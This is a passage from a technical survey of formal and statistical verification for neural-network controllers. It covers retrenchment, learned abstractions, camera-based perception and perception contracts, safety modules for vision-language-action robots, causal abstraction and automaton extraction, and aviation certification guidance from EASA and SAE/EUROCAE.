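In 1998, Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton proposed a different relaxation of refinement, called retrenchment. In a refinement proof, if the two levels correspond before a step, they must correspond after it. Retrenchment adds a condition limiting where this obligation applies and a "concession" describing what may happen instead. For example, the upper level might add integers of any size while the lower level has only 32 bits. The concession would be that the lower level either gets the right sum or reports an overflow.

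The uncorrected vehicle with the imprecise sensor satisfies a retrenchment of this kind. After each control period that starts at a positive position, the vehicle is either still above 0 or less than 0.075 past it. This describes the fault precisely, but the vehicle is still unsafe. Once a step uses the concession, the levels may no longer correspond, and the obligation guarantees nothing about later steps. A safety margin, however, has to hold at every step, so safety carries over from the simple model to the real one.

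### Mappings that hold with a stated confidence

The learner–verifier loop needs a formula for the whole system. When none is available, statistical methods can work from samples instead, and their result holds with a stated confidence. Interpreting that confidence requires knowing which random draw it refers to.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) applies a learned mapping to a neural controller. In a simulation, the controller steers a robot around obstacles to a goal using 24 distance readings and the direction of the goal. An encoder, itself a neural network of a restricted type, compresses the robot's two coordinates and the 24 readings into two numbers, which define a point in a plane called the latent space. Several real states can share a point, so the method learns a set of possible next points for each point.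 It then divides the plane into cells and draws an arrow from each cell to every cell that its points might move to next. If all paths along the arrows from a cell reach the goal without touching an obstacle, the same should hold for every real state that the encoder maps to that cell.

The obstacles have to appear in the plane too. The method samples points from each obstacle, encodes them, draws the smallest convex shape around the encoded points, and enlarges it slightly. The stated confidence, at least 99.99% in the experiments, is the probability that the enlarged shapes cover the obstacles completely and that the method has placed the goal and the outer boundary correctly. This probability is over the draw of sample points, not over the robot's runs or starting positions. If the draw was good, the guarantee covers every real state in the certified cells, but after a bad draw, part of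 an obstacle may stick out of its shape, and a certified run could hit it. A deterministic way of mapping the regions would remove this risk, but it is much slower.

The 99.99% confidence also does not cover the learned dynamics. Reed and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are smooth enough, with a known bound on their smoothness, and that there is enough data to learn an accurate model. If any of these assumptions is false, the confidence figure no longer supports the guarantee. A solver that checks a known formula for all states does not need these assumptions.

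The method certified about 48% of the plane's area on average, in just under two hours including training. The certified share of the robot's states may differ, because the encoder may stretch some regions and compress others. Near an obstacle, two runs started in the same cell, and one reached the goal while the other collided, so no correct method could have certified that cell. The room was fixed and the readings depend on where the robot is, so two numbers could plausibly capture most of what mattered. A system with 26 independent variables would be a much harder test.

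Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, study plants that are themselves random. They divide the state space into cells and store, for each cell and action, upper and lower bounds on the probabilities of what comes next. The link between plant and abstraction is a probabilistic simulation relation, which has three requirements:

- Every starting state of the plant has a related starting state in the abstraction.
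- Related states agree on the facts that the specification mentions.
- For every related pair and every abstract action, the plant has an input, and the abstraction a permitted probability distribution, for which one can draw the two next states together, each with its correct distribution, and get a related pair with probability 1.

Here the mapping relates each plant state to the cell that contains it. To learn bounds on the probability of reaching a target region, the method enlarges the observed next state in each recorded transition into a box big enough to contain the next state from anywhere in the cell under the same random disturbance. The box's size comes from known limits on how strongly the dynamics react to changes in state and input. After a standard statistical correction for the limited sample, the number of boxes inside the target region gives a lower bound on the probability,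 and the number that touch it gives an upper bound.

The method does this for each coordinate separately, which is valid only if the disturbances to different coordinates are independent. For a simulated robot with four state variables, this reduced the memory needed from about 80 gigabytes to 3.4.

The result for this robot contains two probabilities. The 95% confidence means that at least 95% of random datasets collected this way would give correct bounds. If the bounds are correct, the robot reaches its goal with a probability of at least 86.84% over the disturbances during a run. A proof for all states would replace the 95% with certainty, but a random plant could still miss its goal.

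The guaranteed probability of 86.84% required 25,000 transitions for each combination of cell and action. With 810,000 cells and nine actions, that is about 180 billion transitions. A simulator can generate these in hours, but a real robot making one transition per second would need about 5,800 years. With 1,000 transitions per combination, the guaranteed probability drops to 50.15%.

More data also can't establish that a transition is impossible, since it may just not have occurred yet. Every upper bound on a transition's probability therefore stays above 0. If the requirement is "never collides", with no time limit, the abstraction must allow a small chance of a collision at every step, so the guaranteed probability of meeting the requirement is 0. An inductive invariant can exclude collisions forever.

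Reed and colleagues learn dynamics that include the network, so retraining it requires new transition data and a new model. The bounds of Nazeri and colleagues describe only the plant, so a single dataset covers every controller that chooses its actions by cell, and engineers can replace one such controller with another without losing any confidence. The guarantee does not extend to a neural network whose output varies within a cell.

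## Controllers whose inputs are not the specification's variables

Every controller discussed so far takes as input the physical quantities that its specification uses, such as positions, speeds and distances. Many cars and robots instead steer by camera images, and some also take instructions in ordinary language. Their safety requirements still concern distances and speeds, so the network's inputs are no longer the specification's variables.

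### A query with a gap in it

For the vehicle on a line, the check against permitted actions was p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0, where v⁺ was the network's output at p. Now give the vehicle a camera, and let the network N turn an image o into a velocity. The formula becomes

p > 0 → p + T·N(o) > 0.

Nothing in it connects o with p. A verifier would have to let o be any image at all, including one taken at p = 100 while the vehicle is at p = 0.001. Only a network that never outputs a negative velocity could pass, so the formula would reject every controller that ever approaches 0, however well it drives. The intended check needs another condition, Cam(p, o), which is true when the camera could produce image o at position p:

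p > 0 ∧ Cam(p, o) → p + T·N(o) > 0.

The counterpart of Cam for the imprecise position sensor was |m − p| ≤ 0.1, but nobody knows how to write down the condition for a camera. The envelope, its proof, and the link between the network's output and the velocity are still available. The input half of the interface mapping is missing, and without it the intended check cannot be stated.

### Why a proof depends on a camera model

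The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A refinement claim is true or false only once the variables that the two levels share have a fixed meaning.
2. Pixels have no meaning in terms of distance or speed without a model of which scenes produce which images.
3. So any proof that relies on what the images show holds only relative to such a model.

The first premise comes from Abadi and Lamport's register example, where the bits had to be read as integers before the two levels could be compared. Specification languages for robots assume this premise. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the basic statements of these languages are either labels attached to the system's state or functions of the state compared with a threshold. One such statement is "the gap is at least 5 metres", whose truth depends on where the cars are.

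As for the second premise, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, none of which is a distance. The same gap of 20 metres produces different values at noon and at dusk, and a small car nearby can cover the same pixels as a large one farther away. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there was no established method for modelling the range of images a system might receive. A network that drives well may be extracting the distance somehow, but checking that it extracts the right distance again requires knowing which scenes produce which images.

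The conclusion has an exception when an action is safe whatever the image shows, because the proof can then cover all images and needs no camera model. This exception matters for the largest models, although it seems useless for a car, which has to respond to what its camera shows.

### A network in place of the camera

The most direct way to supply Cam is to train a second network g that generates images. It takes the state s and extra numbers z, which account for differences, such as lighting, between images taken in the same state. Feeding g's output into the controller gives a single network that takes the state as input, so the earlier methods apply to it. Cam(s, o) then means that o = g(s, z) for some z in a given range.

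*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this approach to a car that must stop short of an obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times per second. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and are divided into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as safe if the car meets the requirement over 11.9 seconds from every state in the cell and for every image that g can generate.

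| Images drawn by | Method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network, grey | Earlier verifier | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Older network, grey | New procedure | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New network, colour | New procedure | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Probably no controller could have avoided most of the failures. Full braking decelerates this car at about 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. By this calculation, roughly 32% of the starting states are too close to the obstacle for any controller to avoid it, and failures were found in about 35% of the cells. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the procedure had not yet reached.

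The weak point is the image network g. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical images, the older grey network scored 0.449 against images it had not seen and the new colour network scored 0.823. The only version with every cell decided uses the grey network, which is the poorer imitation. A similarity score is only indirect evidence, because safety depends on whether the controller reacts to the generated images as it would to real ones.

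The more accurate perception network was also harder to verify. For the colour test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention layers, with a simpler one. In a separate comparison, with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network's average error in estimating distance was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the simpler one.

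An image network can simplify verification without supplying the interface mapping. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained one network to compress driving-simulator images into codes of eight numbers, and another, the decoder, to redraw the 80 × 64 grey images from them. They joined the decoder to a steering network and checked whole regions of codes. For example, one specification requires every code in the "right turn" region to produce steering to the right. Two steering networks met all five specifications on clean images, and each check took less than a second. When the brightness varied between 50% and 150%, one of them, ResNet18, failed two specifications.

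These results cover the images that the decoder can generate from each region. But Parameshwaran and Wang label the regions by steering action, not by the car's position or speed, and their formal definition selects the images on which the network itself steers that way. The check therefore mainly tests consistency, that is, whether a network that steers to the right on a set of images also does so on the images the decoder generates between them. Without positions or a plant model, it can't show that the car stays on the road. Parameshwaran and Wang plan to add a plant model in later work.

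Other researchers make the image model easier to analyze. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a deterministic network, which draws one image per state and so omits variation in light and weather. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build the map from states to images out of geometric transformations and prove that their reachable sets contain every state the modeled system can reach. Their guarantee does not depend on how well a trained model imitates real images, but it holds only for scenes whose changes in appearance the transformations describe.

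### Assuming a bound on perception error

Some vision-based controllers work in two stages, in which a perception network estimates the state and a controller acts on the estimate. A proof can then leave out the images and assume a limit on how wrong the estimates are. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe such an assumption, called a perception contract. It assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates and must meet two conditions for every x in an invariant R:

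- *Conformance*: in every environment under consideration, the perception network's estimate at x is in M(x).
- *Correctness*: if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the next state is in R.

As a constructed example, suppose the vehicle on a line estimates its position p as m from an image and drives at v = −1.5m. After half a second it is at p − 0.75m, which is positive if m is less than 4p/3. A contract that allows any estimate from 0 to 1.3p is therefore correct, and one line of algebra proves it. The network conforms only if no image makes it overestimate the position by more than 30%. If fog makes the network estimate 2p, the vehicle ends up at −0.5p.

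In the work that Miao and colleagues review, program analysis proves correctness, but researchers only test conformance on data. Their own method uses a contract in reverse while the car drives. It infers the set of states that could have produced each estimate and acts on the most dangerous one. If the contract conforms, the true state is always in this set. But the method learns the set from data, so the set is not guaranteed to contain the true state.

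Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cruise control in different weather conditions. The correction prevented the safety violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system had violated safety, and it made the drives 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the learned sets did not conform, and conformance was the half of the contract that nobody had proved.

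A contract tested in clear weather may not hold in fog. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They count how often perception makes errors of each size in each region of the state space, and use the counts to estimate a range for each error's probability. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that these ranges allow. For a new environment, they collect more data and compute the probability that the error rates there fall within those ranges.

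In a navigation task with simulated sensor noise, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 when conditions had not changed, and 0 in all ten environments with strongly biased estimates. The test can therefore detect that a guarantee no longer applies. But each figure is a median over regions, so the fit may be worse in up to half of them. Peper and colleagues also tested a car that estimates its position from noisy images and must build momentum to climb a hill. They report a success probability of at least 99.9%, but the two starting states they give for this figure are close to the goal, with the car already near top speed.

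### Guarantees from sampled scenes

A statistical guarantee can be obtained without a formula for the camera, as long as scenes can be drawn at random and the system run in them. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train a policy in a simulator and then test it in random scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. As in the learner–verifier loop, they add any failures to the training set and restart the test. If a test ends without a failure, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of failure in a new scenario is at most ε. They write that their simulated humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate only bounds the probability of failure by ε.

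With independent scenarios, N runs without a failure are enough if

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ.

With ε and δ both at 1%, that takes 459 runs. Lowering ε to one in a million takes about 4.6 million.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, applied this test at the 1% level to a cart that balances a pole and to a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The starting region that passed was 6 times the size of the one covered by a control-theoretic proof for a linear model on the cart, and 224 times the size on the quadrotor. These figures differ because the quadrotor's region has many more dimensions; both correspond to stretching the region by about 57% along each axis. Four policies trained with standard methods failed the test, with failure probabilities between 2.5% and 54%. On a real quadrotor flying in wind from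 a large fan, the policies that had passed completed a course on which the linear controller failed.

These policies read a measured state, which for the real quadrotor came from a motion-capture system. The same test would work on a policy that reads images, since it depends only on whether runs succeed. The distribution of scenes would then replace the camera model. As with the random tests of the highway networks, a pass would apply only to scenes drawn in the same way and runs of the tested length.

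### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot actions. The instruction is another input with no counterpart in the plant's state. This doesn't matter for a requirement such as "stay half a metre from obstacles", because a proof can cover all instructions at once. A requirement such as "go to the room named in the instruction" is harder, because someone would have to define which room each possible instruction names.

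Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, observe that existing verifiers handle only networks far smaller than foundation models. They therefore verify a small safety module instead of the large model. The large model outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, and the safety module picks the action from this list and readings from separate safety sensors. In their indoor test, a model called SmolVLA supplies 16 numbers and a laser scanner supplies 11 distances. The safety module has two layers of 32 units and chooses among turning left, turning right and going forward.

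The verifier checks the safety module for *every* possible list of numbers, so the result holds however the large model processes the images or the instruction. The result also needs no camera model. This is the exception to the argument above, and it is useful because the scanner provides an input that has a meaning in the specification. The engineers have also given the policy a decomposition by assigning safety to one of its parts.

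For the SmolVLA version, the verifier certified 91% of the safety module's input space in 45 minutes, and a run-time shield covered the rest. The certificate is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is wrong. It also covers only single decisions, so a further argument, such as an envelope proof, must show that obeying the rules at each step prevents collisions. In simulation, the shield reduced violations from 2.7% of episodes to none, but the success rate fell from 80% to 68%. On a physical robot with a related policy, 28% of episodes without the shield ended in a collision. None of the 18 episodes with it did, though a sample that small is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 15%.

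Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the method excludes hazards that only the camera can reveal, such as a glass too near the edge of a table.

Other work on large models offers weaker assurances. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, sort a model's responses into a fixed set of outcomes, such as commands to a service robot, and sample responses to randomly altered copies of an input. They use the samples to compute a distance around the input within which the chosen command stays the same. The certificate covers only inputs within that distance and does not show that the command is right. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes SafeVLA, which assigns penalties to hazardous behaviour and trains the model to keep their total below a threshold. This training does not prove that the finished model will stay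 below it. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates, while a robot is working, how likely the current attempt is to succeed. The estimate can help an operator decide when to step in, but it does not guarantee any limit on failures.

Tests of these models often include too few trials to support a strong statistical claim. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports ten real-robot trials per task for each method, and with one success in ten, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 2% to 40%. Results can also depend heavily on the camera's position. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy succeeded in 80 of 90 trials with the camera in positions used for training, and in 48 of 90 with the camera elsewhere. The paper's training method raised the second figure to 67. A guarantee computed from the first 90 trials would have greatly overstated the success rate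 for a robot whose camera had been moved.

### Does measured state avoid the problem?

A measured distance comes from a sensor too. A laser scanner times a reflected pulse, and a formula turns the time into metres. Akinwande and colleagues formalize this by treating a controller that reads the state as a special case in which the sensor returns the state unchanged. Every proof about a network that "reads p" therefore includes a very simple sensor model.

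Proofs about cameras and proofs about measured state both depend on an assumption, but the evidence for that assumption is much weaker for cameras. For a distance sensor, the assumption is a bound on one number, which engineers can derive from the physics of the device and test against known distances over the whole range. For a camera, the assumption concerns thousands of numbers that depend on the light, the weather and the appearance of every object in view, and nobody has a complete list of conditions to test. Miao and colleagues likewise write that the limits of learned perception are poorly characterized, unlike those of traditional sensors.

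The difference is still one of degree. A laser pulse can pass through a glass door, and the safety module of Corsi and colleagues would then act on a wrong distance even though its certificate was valid. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt in constant light, however, may be almost as predictable as a distance sensor.

Retraining a controller doesn't affect a laser scanner's error bound, but retraining a perception network can change its estimate for any image. Engineers then have to test conformance again, even though the proof that the contract is correct still holds.

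## Reading a decomposition out of the network's interior

Engineers gave the robot policy a decomposition by building a separate safety module. Ordinary networks aren't designed with one, but training may still produce parts with distinct functions. If researchers found one group of units that estimates the distance to the car ahead and another that compares it with the braking distance, they could write an assertion for each group. They could then assemble a proof as Kolano and colleagues did for the multipliers and the adder.

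### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights already account for everything it does, but in a form that gives people no understanding. They count a simple algorithm as a faithful account of the network if it is a causal abstraction of it, which roughly means that changing a variable inside the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

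Suppose a network has learned to compute a·b + c·d, and the hypothesis is that it first computes u = a·b and w = c·d, then adds them. With inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, this algorithm has u = 2 and w = 12, so it outputs 14. With inputs 5, 6, 7, 8, it has u = 30. Putting the second u into the first run changes the algorithm's output to 30 + 12 = 42. To test whether the network behaves the same way, a researcher copies the activations thought to hold u from the second run into the first and checks whether the network outputs 42. This test is called an interchange intervention, and the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

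The network may spread u across several units. Suppose two units hold h₁ = 2u − w and h₂ = 2w − u, and the network outputs h₁ + h₂. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as the same number of new values, each belonging to at most one variable of the algorithm. Here φ returns u = (2h₁ + h₂)/3 and w = (h₁ + 2h₂)/3. In the first run the units hold −8 and 22. The researcher applies φ to get 2 and 12, replaces the 2 with 30, and applies the inverse to get 48 and −6. These add up to 42, so the network passes.

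| | Refinement mapping | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | States of the whole system | Activations during one evaluation of the network |
| To | States of a specification | Values of an algorithm's variables |
| Must preserve | Visible variables, starting states and allowed steps | The effect of interventions, and the output without any |
| Permitted outputs | Any that the specification allows | Only the algorithm's own |
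| Changes to the interior | None | Replaces internal values, even with combinations that no input produces |

Refinement concerns how a system behaves without intervention. Causal abstraction needs interventions because different algorithms can compute the same function, so we can't tell from a network's outputs alone which one it uses.

### Any network, any algorithm

The alignment map in the example was linear. Most researchers use only linear maps, although the definition allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the relation becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, as long as the interventions use only values that some input could produce and five assumptions hold:

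- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for any digital input.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own share.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. If a layer's activations always identify the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input from them and compute every variable in the algorithm. After an intervention changes those variables, the map can translate them back into activations that produce the algorithm's new output. The map can therefore perform the algorithm's whole computation itself. For example, a network that computes a·b and c·d and adds them would align equally well with an algorithm that computes (a + c)·b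 and c·(d − b) and adds those.

Small controllers may violate the second assumption. The single ReLU in the vehicle's network outputs 0 for every position at or below 0, so its output can't be used to tell those positions apart. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption almost surely holds before training, ignoring rounding.

Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned in practice. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, the two equalities seemed to become hard to access in the third layer. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% even for networks with random weights.

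The other main experiment used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models ever learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of every size before any training.

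A random network that fails the task still does not implement the algorithm under Sutter and colleagues' definition, which requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs on the whole input set. The accuracy score comes from runs with interventions, where the map can supply what the network lacks.

When the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, the learned map's accuracy was low, so it had probably memorized something about the names. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly tracked its ability to do the task. A decomposition found with a simple map, or one that holds on unfamiliar inputs, is therefore better evidence than a high score alone. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and other researchers have found that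 networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so insisting on linear maps can miss real structure.

### Why the safety proofs survive

The theorem undermines a recovered decomposition as evidence of how a network computes. It does not affect a proof like the envelope check, for the following reasons:

1. The safety requirement concerns only visible variables.
2. The network influences those variables only through its outputs.
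3. The proof shows that the output is permitted for every input that can occur.
4. The proof therefore stays valid whichever algorithm someone reads into the interior.

A proof can also compare the network with an algorithm. If the algorithm is safe and the network gives the same output on every input that can occur, the network is safe too. This inference requires only that the outputs match, so it doesn't need the alignment map. Since the theorem *assumes* that the network solves the task, it cannot help prove that the outputs match.

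In practice, the third premise is the most likely to fail. Consider the vehicle on a line with the network

v = −1.5 ReLU(p) − 10 ReLU(p − 3)

and a control period of 0.5 seconds. For positions from 0 to 3, it gives exactly the same output as the safe algorithm v = −1.5p, and a study restricted to that range would find perfect agreement. At p = 4 it outputs −16, which takes the vehicle to −4. Whether this matters depends on where the vehicle can go. If it starts above 0 and no higher than 3, it only moves closer to 0 without reaching it, so it never leaves the range where the two agree. Agreement on a limited set of inputs is enough if that set covers an inductive invariant of the system. The agreement must also hold at every point of the invariant. The trained networks in the equality task were more than 99% accurate, which still allows errors.

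The second premise must be amended for policies with memory. The recurrent policy that had to wait at red lights carried a number m from one run to the next, and its safety proof used the fact that m stays above 0.5 during a hold. We can treat m as an extra output of each run and an extra input to the next. The proof then contains a claim about the network's interior, but the theorem does not undermine that claim, because it follows from the update rule for all values of m and does not depend on an alignment score.

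The premise also depends on nothing interfering with the network while it runs. A hardware fault that flips a bit in a hidden layer is an intervention in the sense above, and a proof about the intact network does not cover it.

A recovered decomposition can still provide guesses for a proof. Suppose an analysis suggests that a unit is positive only if the gap is below 50 metres. If a verifier confirms this for every input, a proof can use it as a lemma, whether or not the unit is really a distance detector. As with learned mappings over physical states, the guess needs no justification once the check succeeds. But complicated alignment maps make poor guesses, because the verifier has to analyze the map as well. In the equality task, the non-linear map had ten layers for a network with three.

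### Extracting an automaton from a policy

Another approach is to extract a simpler program that behaves like the network, and then prove the program correct. The proof applies to the network only if someone also proves that the program matches the network closely enough for the result to carry over.

For the vehicle on a line, suppose the extracted program is v = −1.5p and the network's output always lies within 0.4p of it. In the worst case the network outputs −1.9p, which leaves the vehicle at p − 0.95p = 0.05p, still above 0. But to prove the 0.4p bound, a verifier must examine the whole network for every positive p, which is about as hard as the envelope check. Extraction therefore saves little work for a policy without memory, but it helps more when a policy keeps an internal state and must work correctly over runs of any length.

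Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, treat policies of this kind. Their controller works on an unbounded grid of symbols, much as a person does long addition on squared paper. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. Its internal state is a vector h, and the symbol x that it reads selects the matrix for the update:

hₜ = A[x] hₜ₋₁.

Two more sets of matrices turn hₜ₋₁ into scores for what to write and where to move, and the controller takes the highest-scoring option for each. The controller learns from recordings of an expert program's reads, writes and moves, without seeing the expert's internal states. After training on sums of numbers with at most three digits, some controllers correctly added numbers with 5,000 digits, which can take 50 million consecutive correct steps.

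Even so, tests can't establish correctness for all input lengths. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty binary adder with 14 states that matches the expert on every sum of numbers with up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute a length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs.

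They therefore extract a finite automaton in one of two ways. The first method records the vectors h from many runs, groups those within ε of each other, and merges groups until each group and symbol lead to a single next group. If the merging produces a contradiction, the method halves ε and starts again. The second applies to a variant of the controller in which every column of a matrix is a probability distribution. Extra training pushes each distribution towards a single outcome, and the automaton uses the most probable one.

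Papazov and colleagues then prove that the automaton does exactly what the expert does on every valid input. They relate the automaton's states and the contents of the grid to phases of the expert's algorithm. The relation holds at the start, and each step preserves it while the automaton and the expert take the same action. This is a simulation relation, like those of Lynch and Vaandrager, and it works even if the two have different numbers of states. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated eight such proofs, covering binary and decimal addition and multiplication and a universal controller that can run any program for a binary Turing machine. Short programs check the individual transitions.

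These proofs are about the automata. To extend them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need an assumption, which depends on the extraction method:

- **Graph stability.** No further run of the network would change the automaton extracted by grouping. In one case the automaton stopped changing after 23 sampled runs.
- **Bounded leakage.** In the probabilistic variant, h never strays more than ε from the vector that stands for the automaton's current state, on any valid input and after any number of steps. If the right action's score leads every other by more than ε + 2ρ, where ρ bounds the rounding error in a score, the network and the automaton always act alike.

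The evidence for graph stability comes from a finite sample, and the same work shows that finite samples guarantee little about longer runs. Bounded leakage is also a strong assumption, because it covers runs of every length and small leaks per step do not imply it. If 10⁻⁷ of the probability in the correct state leaked out at every step and never returned, less than 1% would remain there after 50 million steps. Leaked probability may well return, since different states can lead to the same next state, and longer training reduced the leaks to the smallest positive numbers the arithmetic can represent, but neither fact proves that the assumption holds.

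Running the automaton instead of the network avoids both assumptions. This loses nothing for arithmetic, but a driving policy reads continuous quantities, so a finite automaton that replaced it might be very large or drive worse.

### What known parts would add

A decomposition is not necessary if the envelope check already proves safety, but it could make the proof much smaller. A network with 270 ReLUs has up to 2²⁷⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. If the network consisted of two consecutive parts with 135 ReLUs each, and engineers knew a condition on the values passed between them, a verifier could check each part separately, with at most 2 · 2¹³⁵ = 2¹³⁶ combinations in total. The condition would have to be true for everything the first part produces and strong enough to guarantee that the second part is safe. A condition that is too loose would cause false alarms.

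Engineers could also reuse part of the proof after a change. If they retrained only the part that estimates distance, the check of the other part would remain valid, and they would only have to show that the new estimates still meet the condition. They would need to freeze the other part's weights, because ordinary retraining might not preserve the division into parts.

### What aviation authorities ask for

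Approval bodies have their own reason to want known parts. In aviation, engineers assign each function of an aircraft to systems, divide the systems into hardware and software items, and pass requirements down at each stage. According to slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, existing standards rely on people designing software that others can understand and audit, with source code that is traceable to functional requirements. For airborne software items, the relevant standard is DO-178 (ED-12 in Europe). An auditor can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, or a piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

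For a trained network, this chain fails at the last step because, according to the slides, engineers cannot directly connect the detailed design that training produces to the functions the system must perform. An auditor can trace the program that multiplies the weights and adds the results, but a safe network and a dangerous one would run the same program.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, proposes a partial substitute in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It keeps requirements-based assurance at the level of the whole system. Below that level, it adds "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to give confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. Several objectives concern traceability:

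| What applicants have to trace or document | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions of the learned component, linked to those of the system | Fixes the conditions that the training data must cover |
| Data, from their origin through every processing step | Shows where the examples came from and what happened to them |
| Requirements that arise during learning and may have no higher-level source | Sends them back to the system engineers and the safety assessment |

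The trace therefore now leads from operating conditions to data instead of from functions to code. For a camera-based system, the conditions might include weather at the system level, and brightness and blur at the network level. EASA suggests several ways to check that the data are complete, including dividing the range of conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each. Six conditions with ten intervals each would give a million boxes. An example in every box would be good coverage for training but, unlike an envelope check, would not rule out a failure elsewhere in the box.

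*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to keep operating conditions traceable to the networks. An envelope proof could provide that traceability for one safety requirement, but it would not explain the purpose of the rest of the network's behaviour.

EASA also asks for explainability, partly to help with certification and accident investigation. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does matter here, because an investigator who wants to know why a network ordered a descent needs the actual mechanism, and a flexible alignment map can produce a convincing account of a mechanism that the network does not use.

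The regulators compensate for the missing link by limiting where learned components may be used. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only in components below the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, A and B. The draft standard has the same upper limit, level C, and covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. SAE International and EUROCAE leave reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to a later issue. Many learned controllers, including Fulton and Platzer's shielded cruise controller, are trained by reinforcement learning, so the first issue would not cover them.

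The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) has consulted on a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that act without a human present. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA calls the description of operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability in this issue. The page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group on the European side of the standard, still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for December 31, 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.
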